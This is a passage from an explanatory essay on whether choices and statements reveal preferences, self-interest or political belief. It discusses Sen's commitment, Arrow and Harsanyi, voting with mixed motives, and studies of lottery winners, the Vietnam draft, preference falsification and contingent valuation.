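If Anderson's explanation is right, Ines should keep her promises to colleagues she hardly knows, provided that they belong to the group, and she may feel free to cancel on somebody who doesn't. She should stop keeping them if the group falls apart, for example if half of the staff start dropping shifts or the manager replaces most of them with temporary workers. If she cared only about Tomas, she would go on covering for him. A manager who accepted this explanation would let the staff agree on the rules for swaps and would be wary of paying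 a bonus for each promise kept, since a bonus encourages Ines to think about what she gains.

Hausman can still say that Ines ranked the shift first, all things considered, partly because she belonged to the group, and her behaviour is consistent with this. But if Anderson is right about how Ines decided, her reasoning produced the ranking without relying on it. An economist could state the ranking only after finding out which group she thought of herself as acting for.

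### Whose goal is it?

Philip Pettit found it hard to make sense of Sen's stronger claim, that a committed person may not be pursuing her own goals at all. People can change their goals for somebody else's sake, but if Ines intentionally works on Sunday so that Tomas can play chess, then his playing has become one of her goals. Someone who acts intentionally is always trying to bring something about, and it is hard to see how that goal could be anyone's but her own.

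Peter and Schmid report that Pettit does not dispute how much importance Sen gives to commitment. Pettit thinks the theory of rational choice can include commitment if we distinguish "phenomenal" from "non-phenomenal" desires. Roughly, a person feels phenomenal desires as a pull, while non-phenomenal desires show only in what she is ready to do. Ines may feel no wish to spend Sunday at the ovens, but she still has a non-phenomenal desire to do so, because she sets her alarm and goes.

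Ann Cudd's *Commitment as Motivation* presents the difficulty as a dilemma. If a committed act is motivated from outside the person, it doesn't seem to be her own, but if it is motivated from inside, it doesn't replace her goals. Cudd tries to avoid both problems by appealing to what she calls tacit commitments, which regulate what people do without being put into words. Ines may turn up for promised shifts the way she stops at red lights, without having adopted turning up as an aim.

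Sen defended his claim in *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), the keynote paper of the 2004 workshop to which Pettit and Hausman also contributed. He argues that people can follow rules of behaviour that go beyond the pursuit of their own goals, even when those goals include the good of others. In his view, people who live in a society have reason to take account of what others are trying to do, and doing so is not irrational.

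Sen gave an example in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). You are sitting by the window on a plane, enjoying the sun, when the man beside you asks you to pull down the blind so that he can see his screen better and play a computer game. You think the game is a complete waste of time, but you pull down the blind. Sen thinks it would be odd to say that the man's playing the game has become your goal, when you have only let him pursue his own.

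Ines's case is similar because of her opinion of chess. We can test whether she has taken on Tomas's goal by asking what else she would do for it. If she wanted him to play and heard that his train was cancelled, she would think about driving him there or finding him another tournament. If she shrugs and goes on kneading dough, she never had that goal. People do help others without sharing their goals, and Sen is right that a theory which describes them as sharing those goals will make bad predictions.

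Pettit could answer that Ines still has the goal of keeping her word. This seems correct if a goal is anything a person is trying to do. Sen would disagree, because he thinks following a rule isn't a way of pursuing an aim. But he could concede the point without losing much, since a goal of keeping one's word is unlike the goals economists usually put into their models, and we can't infer from it whether the person wants the result.

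Hans Bernhard Schmid defends Sen with a different argument, close to Anderson's. In the symposium that Peter and Schmid introduced, he grants that the objection holds for the goals of individuals. But groups can have goals too, and Schmid argues that these can't be reduced to their members' individual goals. If the bakery's staff share the aim of giving everyone a free Sunday now and then, Ines can act on that aim even though it isn't hers alone.

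### What remains when the words are settled

Much of this dispute is about vocabulary. Hausman and Sen could agree on every fact about Ines: that she needed the money, thought little of chess, felt bound by her promise and went to work. Hausman would say that she preferred the shift and that her promise explains why, while Sen would say that her choice went against one of her preferences. Either could translate the other's sentence into his own terms without learning anything new about her. Gul and Pesendorfer could do the same by reading "prefers" as "chooses", provided they drew no conclusions about her welfare.

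There is also the factual question of whether people ever choose against their own all-things-considered ranking. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that anyone knowingly does what he thinks is worse, but most people would say they have done it.

Suppose that Ines thinks it over on Friday night and concludes that she should take the catering job. The rent is due, and Tomas has a tournament every month and would understand. She picks up the phone, can't face telling him, and works the shift instead. Whether she went against her ranking depends on how we read Hausman's definition of preference. He says that everything that influences a choice, apart from beliefs and constraints, does so through the person's preferences. On this reading, her dread of the phone call must have affected her ranking, since it influenced her choice, and she preferred the shift after all. But he also says that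 the ranking depends on all the considerations the person finds relevant. Ines doesn't regard her dread as a reason for anything, so on the second reading she ranked the catering job first but worked the shift anyway.

If a person's ranking includes everything that moves her, she can depart from it only by a slip or a mistake about her options, so hardly anything could count against the theory. If it includes only what she thinks matters, the theory may well be false of her. Hausman calls the link between preference and choice an axiom that fits people only approximately, not a truth by definition, and he accepts that someone may settle for an option that is good enough when a better one is available. So he should allow that people sometimes act against their rankings, and his disagreement with Sen is then about how often they do so and why.

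With promises, people may do it deliberately. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) that a promise is both a reason to do what was promised and a reason to disregard some other considerations. If Ines treats her promise like this, she doesn't weigh the 400 euros at all. She might agree that the catering job would be the better choice if she did, and still think it right to work the shift, because the point of a promise is that she doesn't reconsider every time a better offer arrives. Hausman could reply that her ranking also takes into account her respect for promises, but then the ranking would only record a decision she made without using it.

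An observer might learn something by giving Ines a way to avoid the phone call. If a friend offers on Friday to ring Tomas for her, she will hand over her phone if she dreads the call, but not if she regards the matter as closed. Handing over the phone is also a choice, as a follower of Gul and Pesendorfer may point out. He could record that she prefers a friend's call to the shift, and the shift to making the call herself. He would still have to ask her whether she thought avoiding the call was worth 300 euros or just couldn't bring herself to make it.

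## Can self-interest be told apart from political belief?

When Ines turned down the caterer, anyone who knew about both offers could see that keeping her promise cost her 300 euros. Political choices are often harder to read, because a person's interests and principles may point the same way. A landlord who votes against rent control may want higher rents, or he may believe that rent control leads to fewer flats and eventually hurts tenants. He may also believe this partly because he is a landlord.

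An election adds a person's vote to everybody else's, so it matters what the vote stands for. It may stand for his interests, in which case it is information about who would gain from a policy, or for his opinion about what the city needs, which could be wrong.

### Where Arrow and Harsanyi drew the line

Arrow (1950), in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, assumed that people can rank whole states of society. Each state specifies what each person consumes, how much each person works and what the government provides, including "the erection of statues to famous men". Arrow called a person's ranking of these states by her own consumption her "tastes", and the ranking she reaches after adding her general standards of fairness her "values". Both are complete rankings, so a person's values in Arrow's sense already include her tastes.

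Suppose a flat tax would leave a surgeon 90,000 euros a year and a progressive tax 75,000. She prefers the flat tax according to her tastes, but may prefer the progressive tax according to her values if she thinks the flat tax takes too much from nurses.

Milton Friedman had pressed the distinction between tastes and values on Arrow, who thought it "by no means clear cut". A man may enjoy his neighbour's well-kept lawn in almost the same way as his own. The market responds only to what he buys for himself, so his pleasure in his neighbour's lawn counts as a value, although it has nothing to do with fairness. The form of a ranking doesn't separate the two either. One person dislikes factory smoke over his land, and another can't bear the thought of heathens in Central Africa. Most people would want a government to listen only to the first complaint, but Arrow pointed out that deciding which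 preferences should count is itself a value judgement.

Values, in Arrow's sense, needn't be moral. He mentions a member of the leisure class who ranks societies by how his income compares with other people's. That ranking depends on more than the man's own consumption, but it isn't a view about justice.

John Harsanyi drew a different line in 1955, with his distinction between subjective and ethical preferences. To find her ethical preferences, the surgeon has to imagine that she has an equal chance of being anyone in the society, with that person's circumstances and tastes. If she maximises expected utility, she will then rank societies by average utility,

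(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n,

where n is the number of people. Suppose there are one surgeon and nine nurses. Under the flat tax the surgeon's utility is 10 and each nurse's is 4, an average of 4.6. Under the progressive tax the figures are 9 and 5, an average of 5.4. Her ethical preference is for the progressive tax.

She may still prefer the flat tax in the subjective sense, and even campaign for it. Harsanyi thought such behaviour morally regrettable but possible. He complained that Arrow's distinction couldn't explain it, because Arrow's values are whatever a person wants after considering everything, including fairness, which makes them subjective preferences in Harsanyi's terms.

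Harsanyi's test is much stricter than asking whether someone is sincere, because it separates one kind of moral reasoning from everything else, including other kinds of moral reasoning. A man who believes that the state has no right to a large share of anyone's earnings may be sincere, and may hold that belief against his own interests. But he didn't reach it by imagining himself in everybody's place, and he might not accept that average utility matters at all.

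### Adding up interests and adding up judgements

In 1977 Sen distinguished between combining people's interests and combining their judgements. Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy (2000) point out in *Consistency between tastes and values* that interests and judgements correspond roughly to Arrow's tastes and values. Sen objected to using one framework for every problem of social choice and, according to Gilardone and Baujard (2013) in *Individual judgments and social choice in Sen's idea of justice and democracy*, found Arrow's inadequate for combining interests.

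Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have 300 euros to share, each wants as much as possible, and they decide by majority vote. They start with 100 each. Ben and Cleo vote to cut Ana's share to 20 and take 140 each. Then Ana and Cleo vote to give Ana 70, Ben 40 and Cleo 190. Two of them can always gain by taking money from the third, so this can go on forever. To say whether any of these votes made things better, we have to compare one person's loss with the others' gains, and ballots don't include that comparison.

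Now suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo are doctors who have to decide which of two treatments a patient needs. Nobody should give Cleo's vote more weight because she would be more upset to lose. What matters is how good their judgement is. If each doctor is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

The vote is more reliable than any one doctor. The same procedure worked badly for dividing money, but it works well here because the votes answer a question of fact.

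Economists came to treat the two problems alike partly by accident. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen traces the study of voting to the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in eighteenth-century France, and welfare economics to Jeremy Bentham, who wanted to add up everyone's utility. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins and others persuaded economists that comparing one person's utility with another's had no scientific basis. Economists who still wanted to judge social welfare could use only each person's ranking, which is the kind of information a ballot provides.

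*What Is the General Welfare* objects that Sen makes standard welfare economics look narrower than it is. The theory places no limit on what a person may want to maximise. Some people may be liberal moral philosophers who want a just society, while others may want to discriminate against a group they dislike. On this view, an economist who adds up utilities has already counted people's political beliefs.

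Counting political beliefs as part of people's welfare can distort the total. Suppose a tax takes 1,000 euros from a rich man, who loses 4 units of welfare, and gives them to a poor man, who gains 10. Twenty other citizens neither pay nor receive anything, but believe that the state should never redistribute income. If we count each of these beliefs as a loss of 1, the total changes from a gain of 6 to a loss of 14. Yet the twenty citizens are no worse off, because they only have an opinion about whether the poor man's gain justifies the tax. If the tax makes some of them miserable, their misery should be counted, because it affects their welfare.

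### An election won on mixed motives

The philosopher Jonathan Wolff showed in 1994 what can happen when some people vote for their interests and others for the common good. Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) retells his example. In a version with 100 voters, policy A benefits 40 and policy B benefits the other 60. Only 20 voters think A is better for society as a whole. This belief is equally common in both groups, so 8 of the 40 hold it and 12 of the 60.

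The result depends on which question the voters answer:

| How people vote | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes their own interest | 40 | 60 |
| Everyone votes for what they think is the common good | 20 | 80 |
| The 40 vote their interest, the 60 vote for the common good | 52 | 48 |

B wins easily if everyone is selfish, and even more easily if everyone is public-spirited. A wins only when the two motives mix, because then all 40 people who gain from A vote for it, and so do the 12 who would gain from B but think A is better for society.

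Of the 52 people who voted for A, 32 think that B would be better for everyone. A government would be wrong to take the result as a moral endorsement of A, or to conclude that A benefits most people. Wolff wrote that we can't rely on democratic voting to reveal "either the majority interest or the common good".

The example doesn't need such neat numbers. If k of the 60 public-spirited voters think A is better, A gets 40 + k votes and wins when k is more than 10. More generally, let a be the share of voters who benefit from A and vote for it, and p the share of the others who believe in A. Then A wins when

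a + (1 − a)p > 1/2.

With a = 0.4, p has to be more than one sixth, and with a = 0.3, more than two sevenths, or about 29%. A small group with a common interest therefore needs a fair number of mistaken idealists on its side.

The 20 believers in A must be mistaken if B really is better for society. If the 60 were always right about the common good, they would all vote for B and win. The result also depends on who holds which belief. If all 20 believers in A were among those who benefit from it, the other 60 would vote for B, and A would lose 60 to 40. This may be more realistic, since people tend to think that what suits them is also good for the country.

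Christiano, in *Voting and Democracy*, separates what people aim at when they vote from what they ought to aim at, and Wolff's example is a reason to care about what they ought to aim at. Officials could try to get everyone to answer the same question by printing "Which policy is best for society?" at the top of the ballot paper, but the 40 could still vote for their own benefit. Officials could also survey every voter about both what would benefit them and what they think is best for society, though some people hide their political views when they answer surveys.

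### The price of voting for a belief

A selfish voter has surprisingly little reason to vote for her own interests. Take the woman who had worked out that an income tax cut was worth 600 euros a year to her, and suppose that she thinks the cut unjust. If there is one chance in 100,000 that her vote decides the referendum, voting against the cut costs her

600 × 1/100,000 = 0.006 euros

on average for each year of the tax cut, or a little more than half a cent. If voting for what she believes is worth even one cent a year to her, she will vote against it. Had the decision been hers alone, following her belief would have cost her the full 600 euros.

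Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky built a theory of voting on this difference in *Democracy and Decision* (1993). In their account, which *Voting and Causal Responsibility* (2013) calls "expressive", people can use a vote to express what they care about, much as a football fan cheers without expecting to affect the score. According to the reading notes on adambrown.info, Brennan and Lomasky assumed that people have the same motives everywhere, but that markets and elections bring out different ones.

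This is a reason to treat votes as better evidence of political belief than purchases, but they are poor evidence of how strongly someone holds the belief. The woman's vote against the cut shows only that expressing her view was worth more to her than half a cent, not that she would give up 600 euros for it. All 100,000 voters could vote for a fine-sounding law that costs each of them 600 euros, although none would have chosen it if the decision had been theirs alone.

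Because one vote is so unlikely to affect the result, a man risks as little by voting out of spite towards a minority as by voting out of concern for it. He also has little incentive to find out whether the policy he favours would work, which makes Wolff's mistaken idealists more plausible.

The calculation is different for someone who cares about other people. If the tax cut costs each of 100,000 citizens 600 euros' worth of public services, the total loss is 60 million euros, so a vote with a one in 100,000 chance of preventing it is worth 600 euros on average to them together. A public-spirited voter may therefore be trying to affect the outcome, and not merely expressing herself. Voters with either motive will often vote against their own interests, so their ballots can't show which motive they have.

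### What surveys found about personal stakes

If people give up so little by voting for their beliefs, their personal circumstances should have little effect on how they vote. Sears, Lau and colleagues (1980), in *Self-Interest vs. Symbolic Politics in Policy Attitudes and Presidential Voting*, tested this with a 1976 American election survey. They looked at four disputed issues: unemployment, national health insurance, law and order, and busing, the policy of sending children to schools further away so that black and white pupils would study together. For each issue, they compared people who had a direct personal stake, such as the unemployed or uninsured, with people who did not.

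These stakes had very little effect on either policy views or votes. Symbolic attitudes had large effects. Sears and colleagues used this term for long-standing loyalties and dislikes, which they measured by whether people were liberal or conservative, which party they identified with and how racially prejudiced they were. They also tested whether self-interest mattered more among people who put private life before public affairs, considered the issue a major national problem or knew a lot about politics, and found that it did not in any of these groups.

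Lau and Heldman (2009), in *Self-Interest, Symbolic Attitudes, and Support for Public Policy*, found that the pattern lasted in American election surveys from 1972 to 2004. Throughout that period, symbolic attitudes predicted views on health insurance and on guaranteed jobs and incomes much better than personal stakes did. Knowing more about politics or feeling more strongly about it didn't increase the effect of self-interest, though Lau and Heldman found some evidence that people's social surroundings did.

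However, a statistical comparison that holds ideology fixed can hide the effect of interest. These invented figures show how:

| | Liberals | Conservatives | Support for public insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people without insurance | 70, of whom 56 support it | 30, of whom 6 support it | 62% |
| 100 people with insurance | 30, of whom 24 support it | 70, of whom 14 support it | 38% |

Among both the insured and the uninsured, 80% of liberals and 20% of conservatives support public insurance. Someone who compares only people with the same ideology will conclude that having insurance makes no difference. But overall, support is 24 points higher among the uninsured than among the insured. If going without insurance turned some people into liberals, this gap is at least partly an effect of self-interest. If poor people are more often both liberal and uninsured for some other reason, the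 gap may not be an effect of self-interest.

Sears and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't definitively rule out long-term self-interest as a source of symbolic attitudes. Their findings are strong evidence that voters don't revise their politics whenever their circumstances change, but weaker evidence about where a lifelong political outlook comes from.

They also don't show that people vote for the common good. Racial prejudice was one of the symbolic attitudes that predicted votes, and a white voter who opposes busing out of prejudice isn't pursuing his material interests or anyone's idea of justice. Symbolic attitudes, like Arrow's values, include everything that goes beyond a person's own situation.

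Voters seem to respond more to how the national economy is doing than to their own finances. This could reflect public spirit, but *From Partisan Policy to Income to Consumption to Utility to Votes* argues that self-interested voters could behave this way too. For instance, a bricklayer whose wages haven't changed may worry about rising unemployment because he could lose his job too.

Self-interest is easier to detect when people's stakes are clear. Dennis Chong, Jack Citrin and Patricia Conley asked Americans by telephone about the state pension system, health benefits and the tax deduction for mortgage interest. They first prompted some people to think about their own interests and others to think about the country, and gave the rest no prompt. According to a summary on adambrown.info, people with a clear stake were harder to sway by appeals to values, while people who had little stake,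 or who were prompted to think about the country, relied more on values.

Reny and Sears (2020), in *Symbolic Politics and Self-Interest in Post-ACA Health Insurance Coverage*, compared people's opinions of the 2010 American health-care reform with their insurance purchases. Their opinions followed their abstract values more than their finances, but self-interest played some part in their decisions to buy insurance. Brennan and Lomasky would expect this difference, because a man who dislikes the reform loses nothing by telling a pollster so, but loses money if he refuses to buy a policy that would leave him better off financially.

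### A senator's vote

A US senator's vote is public, is one of a hundred, and can lose the senator the next election. In *How Do Senators Vote?* (1996), the economist Steven Levitt treated each senator's position as a weighted average of what the state's voters want, what the party wants and the senator's own ideology. He couldn't observe ideology, so he assumed it stays the same throughout a career. Any change in a senator's voting must then come from a change in what the voters or the party want. If the voters move 20 points to the left on some scale, the party stays put and the senator moves 5 points to the left, the voters' weight is one quarter.

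Levitt found that voters' wishes had only about a quarter of the weight in how senators voted. The party line had some influence, and the senator's own ideology counted most. We would expect a politician who cared only about re-election to follow the voters more closely.

But Levitt's method counts whatever stays constant about a senator as ideology. Lasting ties to the oil industry, or the hope of a well-paid job there after leaving office, would affect a senator's votes as steadily as a conviction. The result therefore shows that senators don't simply do what their voters want, but not that they vote on principle instead.

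### Winning the lottery

Rich people are more conservative on average, but this could be because money makes people conservative, because conservatives earn more, or because both come from having rich parents. Lotteries help to separate these explanations. People who buy tickets may differ from people who don't, but among those who buy the same tickets, chance alone decides how much each person wins.

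Doherty, Gerber and Green (2006), in *Personal Income and Attitudes toward Redistribution*, interviewed 342 people who had won a lottery in an eastern American state between 1983 and 2000. Those who had won more were more hostile to estate taxes than those who had won less, but only slightly more hostile to government redistribution. Their broader views about inequality and social insurance differed little. According to Econlib, three of the four general questions about inequality gave results in an unexpected direction. With only 342 winners, the study could have missed a moderate effect on these broader views.

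Nattavudh Powdthavee and Andrew Oswald found a broader effect in Britain. *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?* compares two explanations of people's politics, ethical conviction and self-interest. They used a survey that contacts the same people every year, so they could compare lottery winners' views before and after they won. According to Thinking Slowly (2014), 4,277 people in the survey reported a win between 1996 and 2009.

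Lottery winners tended to move towards a right-wing party and to become less egalitarian. Marginal Revolution's *Does money make lottery winners more right-wing?* (2014) reports that the wins went up to £200,000 and that people who won more moved further. HuffPost notes that they were also more likely to approve of the existing distribution of income and wealth. People who buy more tickets win more often, so the lottery is not quite the truly random way of making people rich that Thinking Slowly calls it. Comparing people with their earlier selves removes differences that stay the same, but it doesn't help if a person starts gambling more just as his politics are changing.

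The Swedish results in Lindqvist's *Participation and Preferences* are closer to the American ones. Swedish winners became more negative towards taxes on wealth, property and inheritance, though the effect shrank over the years as the money ran out. Their other political views also tended to move right, but too little to rule out chance. There was no sign that winning changed people's moral values or made them think that hard work matters more for success.

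In all three studies, money made people less egalitarian in at least some respects, and the American and Swedish studies suggest that the clearest change was in attitudes to taxes the winners might have to pay themselves. If only the winners' moral views had changed, the change would probably have extended beyond those taxes. But winning money is a pleasant and fairly mild political experience, and a different kind of lottery had a larger effect.

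### A number in the draft

On 1 December 1969, US officials drew all 366 possible birthdays from a glass jar to decide the order in which young men would be drafted for the Vietnam War. Men whose birthdays were drawn early could expect to be called up, while those whose birthdays were drawn late were safe.

Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker used the Vietnam draft lottery in *Caught in the Draft* (2011). Researchers had interviewed a national sample of students in their last year of high school in 1965 and again in 1973, so Erikson and Stoker knew what the men had thought before the lottery gave them numbers. Men with low numbers became more opposed to the war than men with high ones. They also became more liberal in general and more likely to vote for Democrats, and more of them gave up the party they had supported as teenagers. Military service didn't explain the difference. Some of it remained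 when researchers interviewed the men again in the 1990s.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that personal stakes barely matter in politics. The surveys of the 1970s mostly compared people whose stakes were moderate or uncertain, whereas a low draft number was a clear threat to a man's life, and the government was responsible for that threat.

These votes are also hard to explain as selfish calculation. One vote in the 1972 presidential election had almost no chance of keeping a man out of the army, so a purely selfish voter had hardly more reason to choose the anti-war candidate than to stay at home. The lottery winners' answers to an interviewer likewise couldn't lower their taxes. In both cases people seem to have changed what they felt or believed, and then voted or answered accordingly.

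### What a random stake can show about one person

Random assignment lets researchers measure the average effect of a stake, but they learn much less from it about any particular person. Suppose that 60 out of 100 men with low numbers oppose the war, compared with 45 out of 100 with high numbers, and that the groups are otherwise alike. Then about 45 of the men with low numbers would have opposed the war anyway.

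A low number could have turned some men against the war and made others more favourable to it, since a man who expects to fight may persuade himself that the war is worth fighting. If it only turned men against the war, it turned 15. If it also made 10 men more favourable, it must have turned 25 others against the war to produce the same totals. The figures are compatible with any number from 15 to 55 turning against it, so the chance that an opponent picked at random from the 60 opposes the war because of his number is between 25% and 92%. We can't tell which opponents were influenced this way, and many of them couldn't tell either.

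Even if we knew that a man who opposed the war would have supported it had he drawn a safe draft number, he might still be sincere. His low number gave him a reason to read about Vietnam, and he may have learned things that would have changed his mind even with a safe number, if he had read them. He may have spent more time with other men who were at risk and picked up their opinions. Or fear may have made him too ready to believe bad news about the war. He believes what he says in all three cases. Only in the last is there something wrong with how he came to believe it, and even then he could be right that the war was a mistake.

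Sen's idea of positional objectivity helps explain this. As Gilardone and Baujard explain, he held that what people observe depends on their position. Someone on Earth and someone in space will judge the size of the moon relative to the sun differently, but anyone in the same position would see the same thing. Sen's positions include traits such as short sight or knowledge of a language, as well as physical location. A low draft number could similarly make the war's harm to soldiers easier to see. But a position can also hide things, and the man may give little thought to what would happen to people in South Vietnam if the Americans left.

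How long a view lasts is some evidence of sincerity. By the 1990s the draft had been over for about twenty years, and the men had nothing to gain from disliking a war that had ended in 1975. Those who still held the views they had formed because of their draft numbers were probably not pretending. Swedish lottery winners' opposition to wealth taxes faded, which is harder to interpret. They may have complained about the taxes only while they had to pay them, or they may have sincerely thought the taxes unfair while they could see the effect on their savings, and later stopped thinking about them.

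People often treat hypocrisy as proof that a political belief is fake. Gravel and colleagues imagine Bob, a member of parliament who campaigns against illegal immigration but employs Anita, an illegal immigrant, as a babysitter. She charges little, the children like her, and she doesn't complain when Bob and his wife come home two hours late. To test whether Bob's tastes fit his values, Gravel and colleagues suppose that everyone shares his tastes and combine them by a rule he accepts, such as adopting any policy that benefits everyone. Bob fails the test because everyone would want a babysitter like Anita, so the combined ranking would put open immigration above the restrictions he demands in parliament.

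Bob could pass the test by dismissing Anita or by changing his mind about immigration, and the test doesn't determine which he should do. It also doesn't show that his speeches are dishonest. When Bob hires Anita, his family gets all the benefit and the number of illegal immigrants in work rises by one at most, whereas a law would change what everybody does. He may sincerely want a law that would stop him too, just as a driver who speeds may vote for speed cameras.

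A landlord who opposes rent control can't prove his sincerity by pointing to his arguments, since his financial interest would make them attractive to him anyway. If he sells his flats and still opposes rent control ten years later, he probably meant it. If he changes his mind within a month of selling, he may have been pretending all along, or his beliefs may have really changed because he now pays rent and no longer reads the landlords' newsletter.

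## Do people's statements reveal more than their choices?

The quickest way to find out why a landlord opposes rent control is to ask him. Sen thought that economists ignored good evidence by refusing to ask people such questions. People can tell us things that none of their choices would show, such as what the landlord would want if he were a tenant.

Many economists reply that people can say what they like without consequence. A 1994 article from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, made this objection to surveys that ask what people would pay to protect nature. Respondents lose nothing by answering wrongly, so they have little incentive to make the effort that an accurate answer takes, whereas someone who buys the wrong shoes has to wear them.

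The objection is fair, but it applies to some choices too. Voting in a large referendum takes hardly more effort than answering a pollster, and people can also make choices to mislead others. Many statements that take little effort are still true, since most people have no reason to lie about, for example, whether they like the window seat. But statements also have weaknesses that have little to do with effort.

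### Who is listening

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for when people misreport what they want because of what others will think. He argued that many Soviet citizens in the late 1980s opposed the regime but believed others supported it. They kept quiet, and their silence helped mislead everyone else.

It can happen in democracies too. In 1968 most white Americans greatly overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation. More recently, American college graduates reported less support for immigration restrictions when interviewers asked them directly than they revealed through a less obtrusive method.

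Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, tested how much an audience matters. In 2018 they recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area and offered each an extra dollar to authorise a donation to the Federation for American Immigration Reform, a group that wants much less immigration. The donation cost participants nothing. To make the group's position clear, the researchers quoted its founder, who had written that European-American culture needs a European-American majority to survive.

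Half of the participants learned that the results would appear online only as percentages. The others learned that the website would show their individual decisions, with hints that their names might appear too, although the researchers never published any names. The researchers also told half of the participants that Hillary Clinton had won Pittsburgh's county in 2016, and the other half that Donald Trump had won its metropolitan area. Both statements were true. These shares of people authorised the donation:

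| What they learned | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton won the county | 30% | 20% |
| Trump won the metropolitan area | 31% | 33% |

The news about the election didn't change how many people donated in private, so it doesn't seem to have changed what they thought of immigrants. But it changed what they were willing to do in front of their neighbours. A third fewer people donated in public than in private among those who had heard about Clinton's victory, while there was no such gap among those who had heard about Trump's.

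A simplified version of the researchers' model shows how this can happen. Suppose a man opposes immigration and donating is worth V to him. He cares about other people's approval with strength h, and he thinks that a share P of them agree with him. If onlookers take his decision at face value, donating wins him the approval of those who agree, worth hP, and refusing wins him the approval of the rest, worth h(1 − P). He donates in public only if V + hP is more than h(1 − P), which means

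V > h(1 − 2P).

Let V be 1 and h be 10. If he thinks that 43% of people agree with him, the right-hand side is 1.4 and he refuses. If he thinks that 50% do, it is zero and he donates. These percentages are roughly participants' average guesses about local support for the founder's statement after hearing about Clinton's and Trump's victories, respectively. Participants guessed after deciding about the donation, so the decision may have influenced their guesses.

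The experiment can't show whether Trump's victory removed a stigma or Clinton's created one, though an earlier experiment, run around the 2016 election, suggests that Trump's removed one. The private figure of 30% also doesn't measure how many people were hostile to immigrants, because somebody with no views on immigration might take the dollar. Bursztyn and colleagues assume that tolerant people would pay more than a dollar to avoid being associated with the group, which is plausible for some of them but surely not all.

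Authorising a donation is a choice, and it earned the participants real money. So an audience can distort choices as well as statements. An economist who relied only on choices would have reached different conclusions about the same town depending on who was watching.

In a second experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues asked about 1,800 Democrats to divide two dollars between themselves and someone who had authorised the donation. The Democrats gave more if the donor had acted in public in an area that Trump had won. The researchers infer that the Democrats thought such a donor might only be going along with his neighbours.

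The reasons people give can also depend on their audience. In one experiment in *Disguising Prejudice*, all the participants read about a study claiming that immigrants increase crime, then decided whether to donate publicly to an anti-immigrant group. They were much more likely to donate if others would be able to see that they had read about the study. If asked why, some of these donors would presumably have cited crime. But the study can't have been their whole reason, because participants donated less often when others couldn't see that they had read about it.

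### What the question asks

Even when their answers are anonymous, people may still want to think well of themselves, and a survey lets them feel generous without spending anything. *Self-image and valuation of moral goods* uses this to explain why people sometimes say they would pay far more for a good cause than they actually pay.

This matters to governments and courts, which sometimes need a value for things that nobody sells. For example, after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, lawyers and economists argued about what the damage was worth to people who would never go there. One method, called contingent valuation, is to ask people how much they would pay to protect such a place.

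Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, argued that the answers aren't prices at all. They conducted a telephone survey around Vancouver with three groups of people. The first group put a value on a long list of services, including wildlife protection, parks, clean air, safe water and preparation for disasters. They then said how much of that amount should go to disaster preparation, and how much of that to rescue equipment and staff. The second group started with disaster preparation, and the third valued only the rescue equipment and staff. Bishop (2018), in *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation*, gives the average answers:

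| | First group | Second group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole list | $136 | | |
| Disaster preparation | $29 | $152 | |
| Rescue equipment and staff | $14 | $75 | $123 |

People offered about as much for rescue equipment alone as for the whole list, which they valued at $136. They offered either $123 or $14 for the same equipment, depending on where the questions started. Shoppers wouldn't normally pay almost as much for one item as for a full trolley.

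Kahneman and Knetsch suggested that the respondents were buying moral satisfaction. If someone feels that about 130 dollars is a decent amount to give to a good cause, she will offer roughly the same amount however much the cause includes. Her answer is then evidence that she approves of the cause, but not much evidence of what rescue equipment is worth to her.

Other surveys support this reading. Kahneman and Ritov (1994), in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, described public problems in a sentence or two, then asked some people what they would contribute to a solution and others for their opinion of it. In a related study of 16 issues, *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, the average amounts people offered closely followed people's ratings of each threat's importance. People also offered somewhat more to repair harm that humans had caused than harm with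 natural causes. Someone who only wanted clean water for herself would have no reason to pay more when a factory had caused the pollution.

The philosopher Mark Sagoff thinks that such surveys mix up what a person wants for herself, as a consumer, with what she thinks, as a citizen, the community should do. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he describes asking his students about Mineral King, a wild valley in California where Disney had planned a ski resort. Few wanted to visit the valley as it was, and many more would have gone there to ski. But when he asked whether the government should have allowed the resort, almost all said no.

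The students' answers were consistent, because a person can want to ski in a valley and still think that nobody should build a ski resort there. Sagoff concludes that asking how much the students would pay for their opinion is a mistake. An opinion about public policy needs reasons, and the amount people would pay for it doesn't make it any better, just as we wouldn't settle a trial by asking the jurors what they would pay for each verdict.

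A survey's wording can affect which role people answer in. *Willingness to Pay for Public Goods* found that a psychological model of altruism explained what people said they would pay for a better environment, except when the survey described the payment as a tax.

One reply from economists is that citizens care about costs too. A student who opposes the ski resort might change his mind if protecting the valley cost every household 5,000 dollars a year, and a survey can be used to find the cost at which he would. Most recent surveys ask about a tax, often as if in a referendum, which is a natural question to put to a citizen.

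Bishop also argues that moral satisfaction should count. He relies on James Andreoni's idea of a "warm glow", the benefit people get from giving something themselves. Suppose a woman would give 20 dollars to protect grizzly bears. If another donor gave the 20 dollars instead, she might value the extra protection at 12 dollars. If another donor withdrew 20 dollars whenever she gave, so that the bears gained nothing, she might still pay 8 dollars to take part. Bishop sees no reason to leave out the 8 dollars, since giving makes her better off.

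He doesn't think the warm glow explains the Vancouver results either. Similar inconsistencies appear when people value ordinary private goods, and even in experiments where they spend real money. *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (Baron and Greene, 1996) reports 11 experiments whose results generally didn't fit the warm glow, or the idea that people treat their answers as contributions. So the Vancouver survey is good evidence that people had no settled price for rescue equipment, but weaker evidence that they were buying moral satisfaction.

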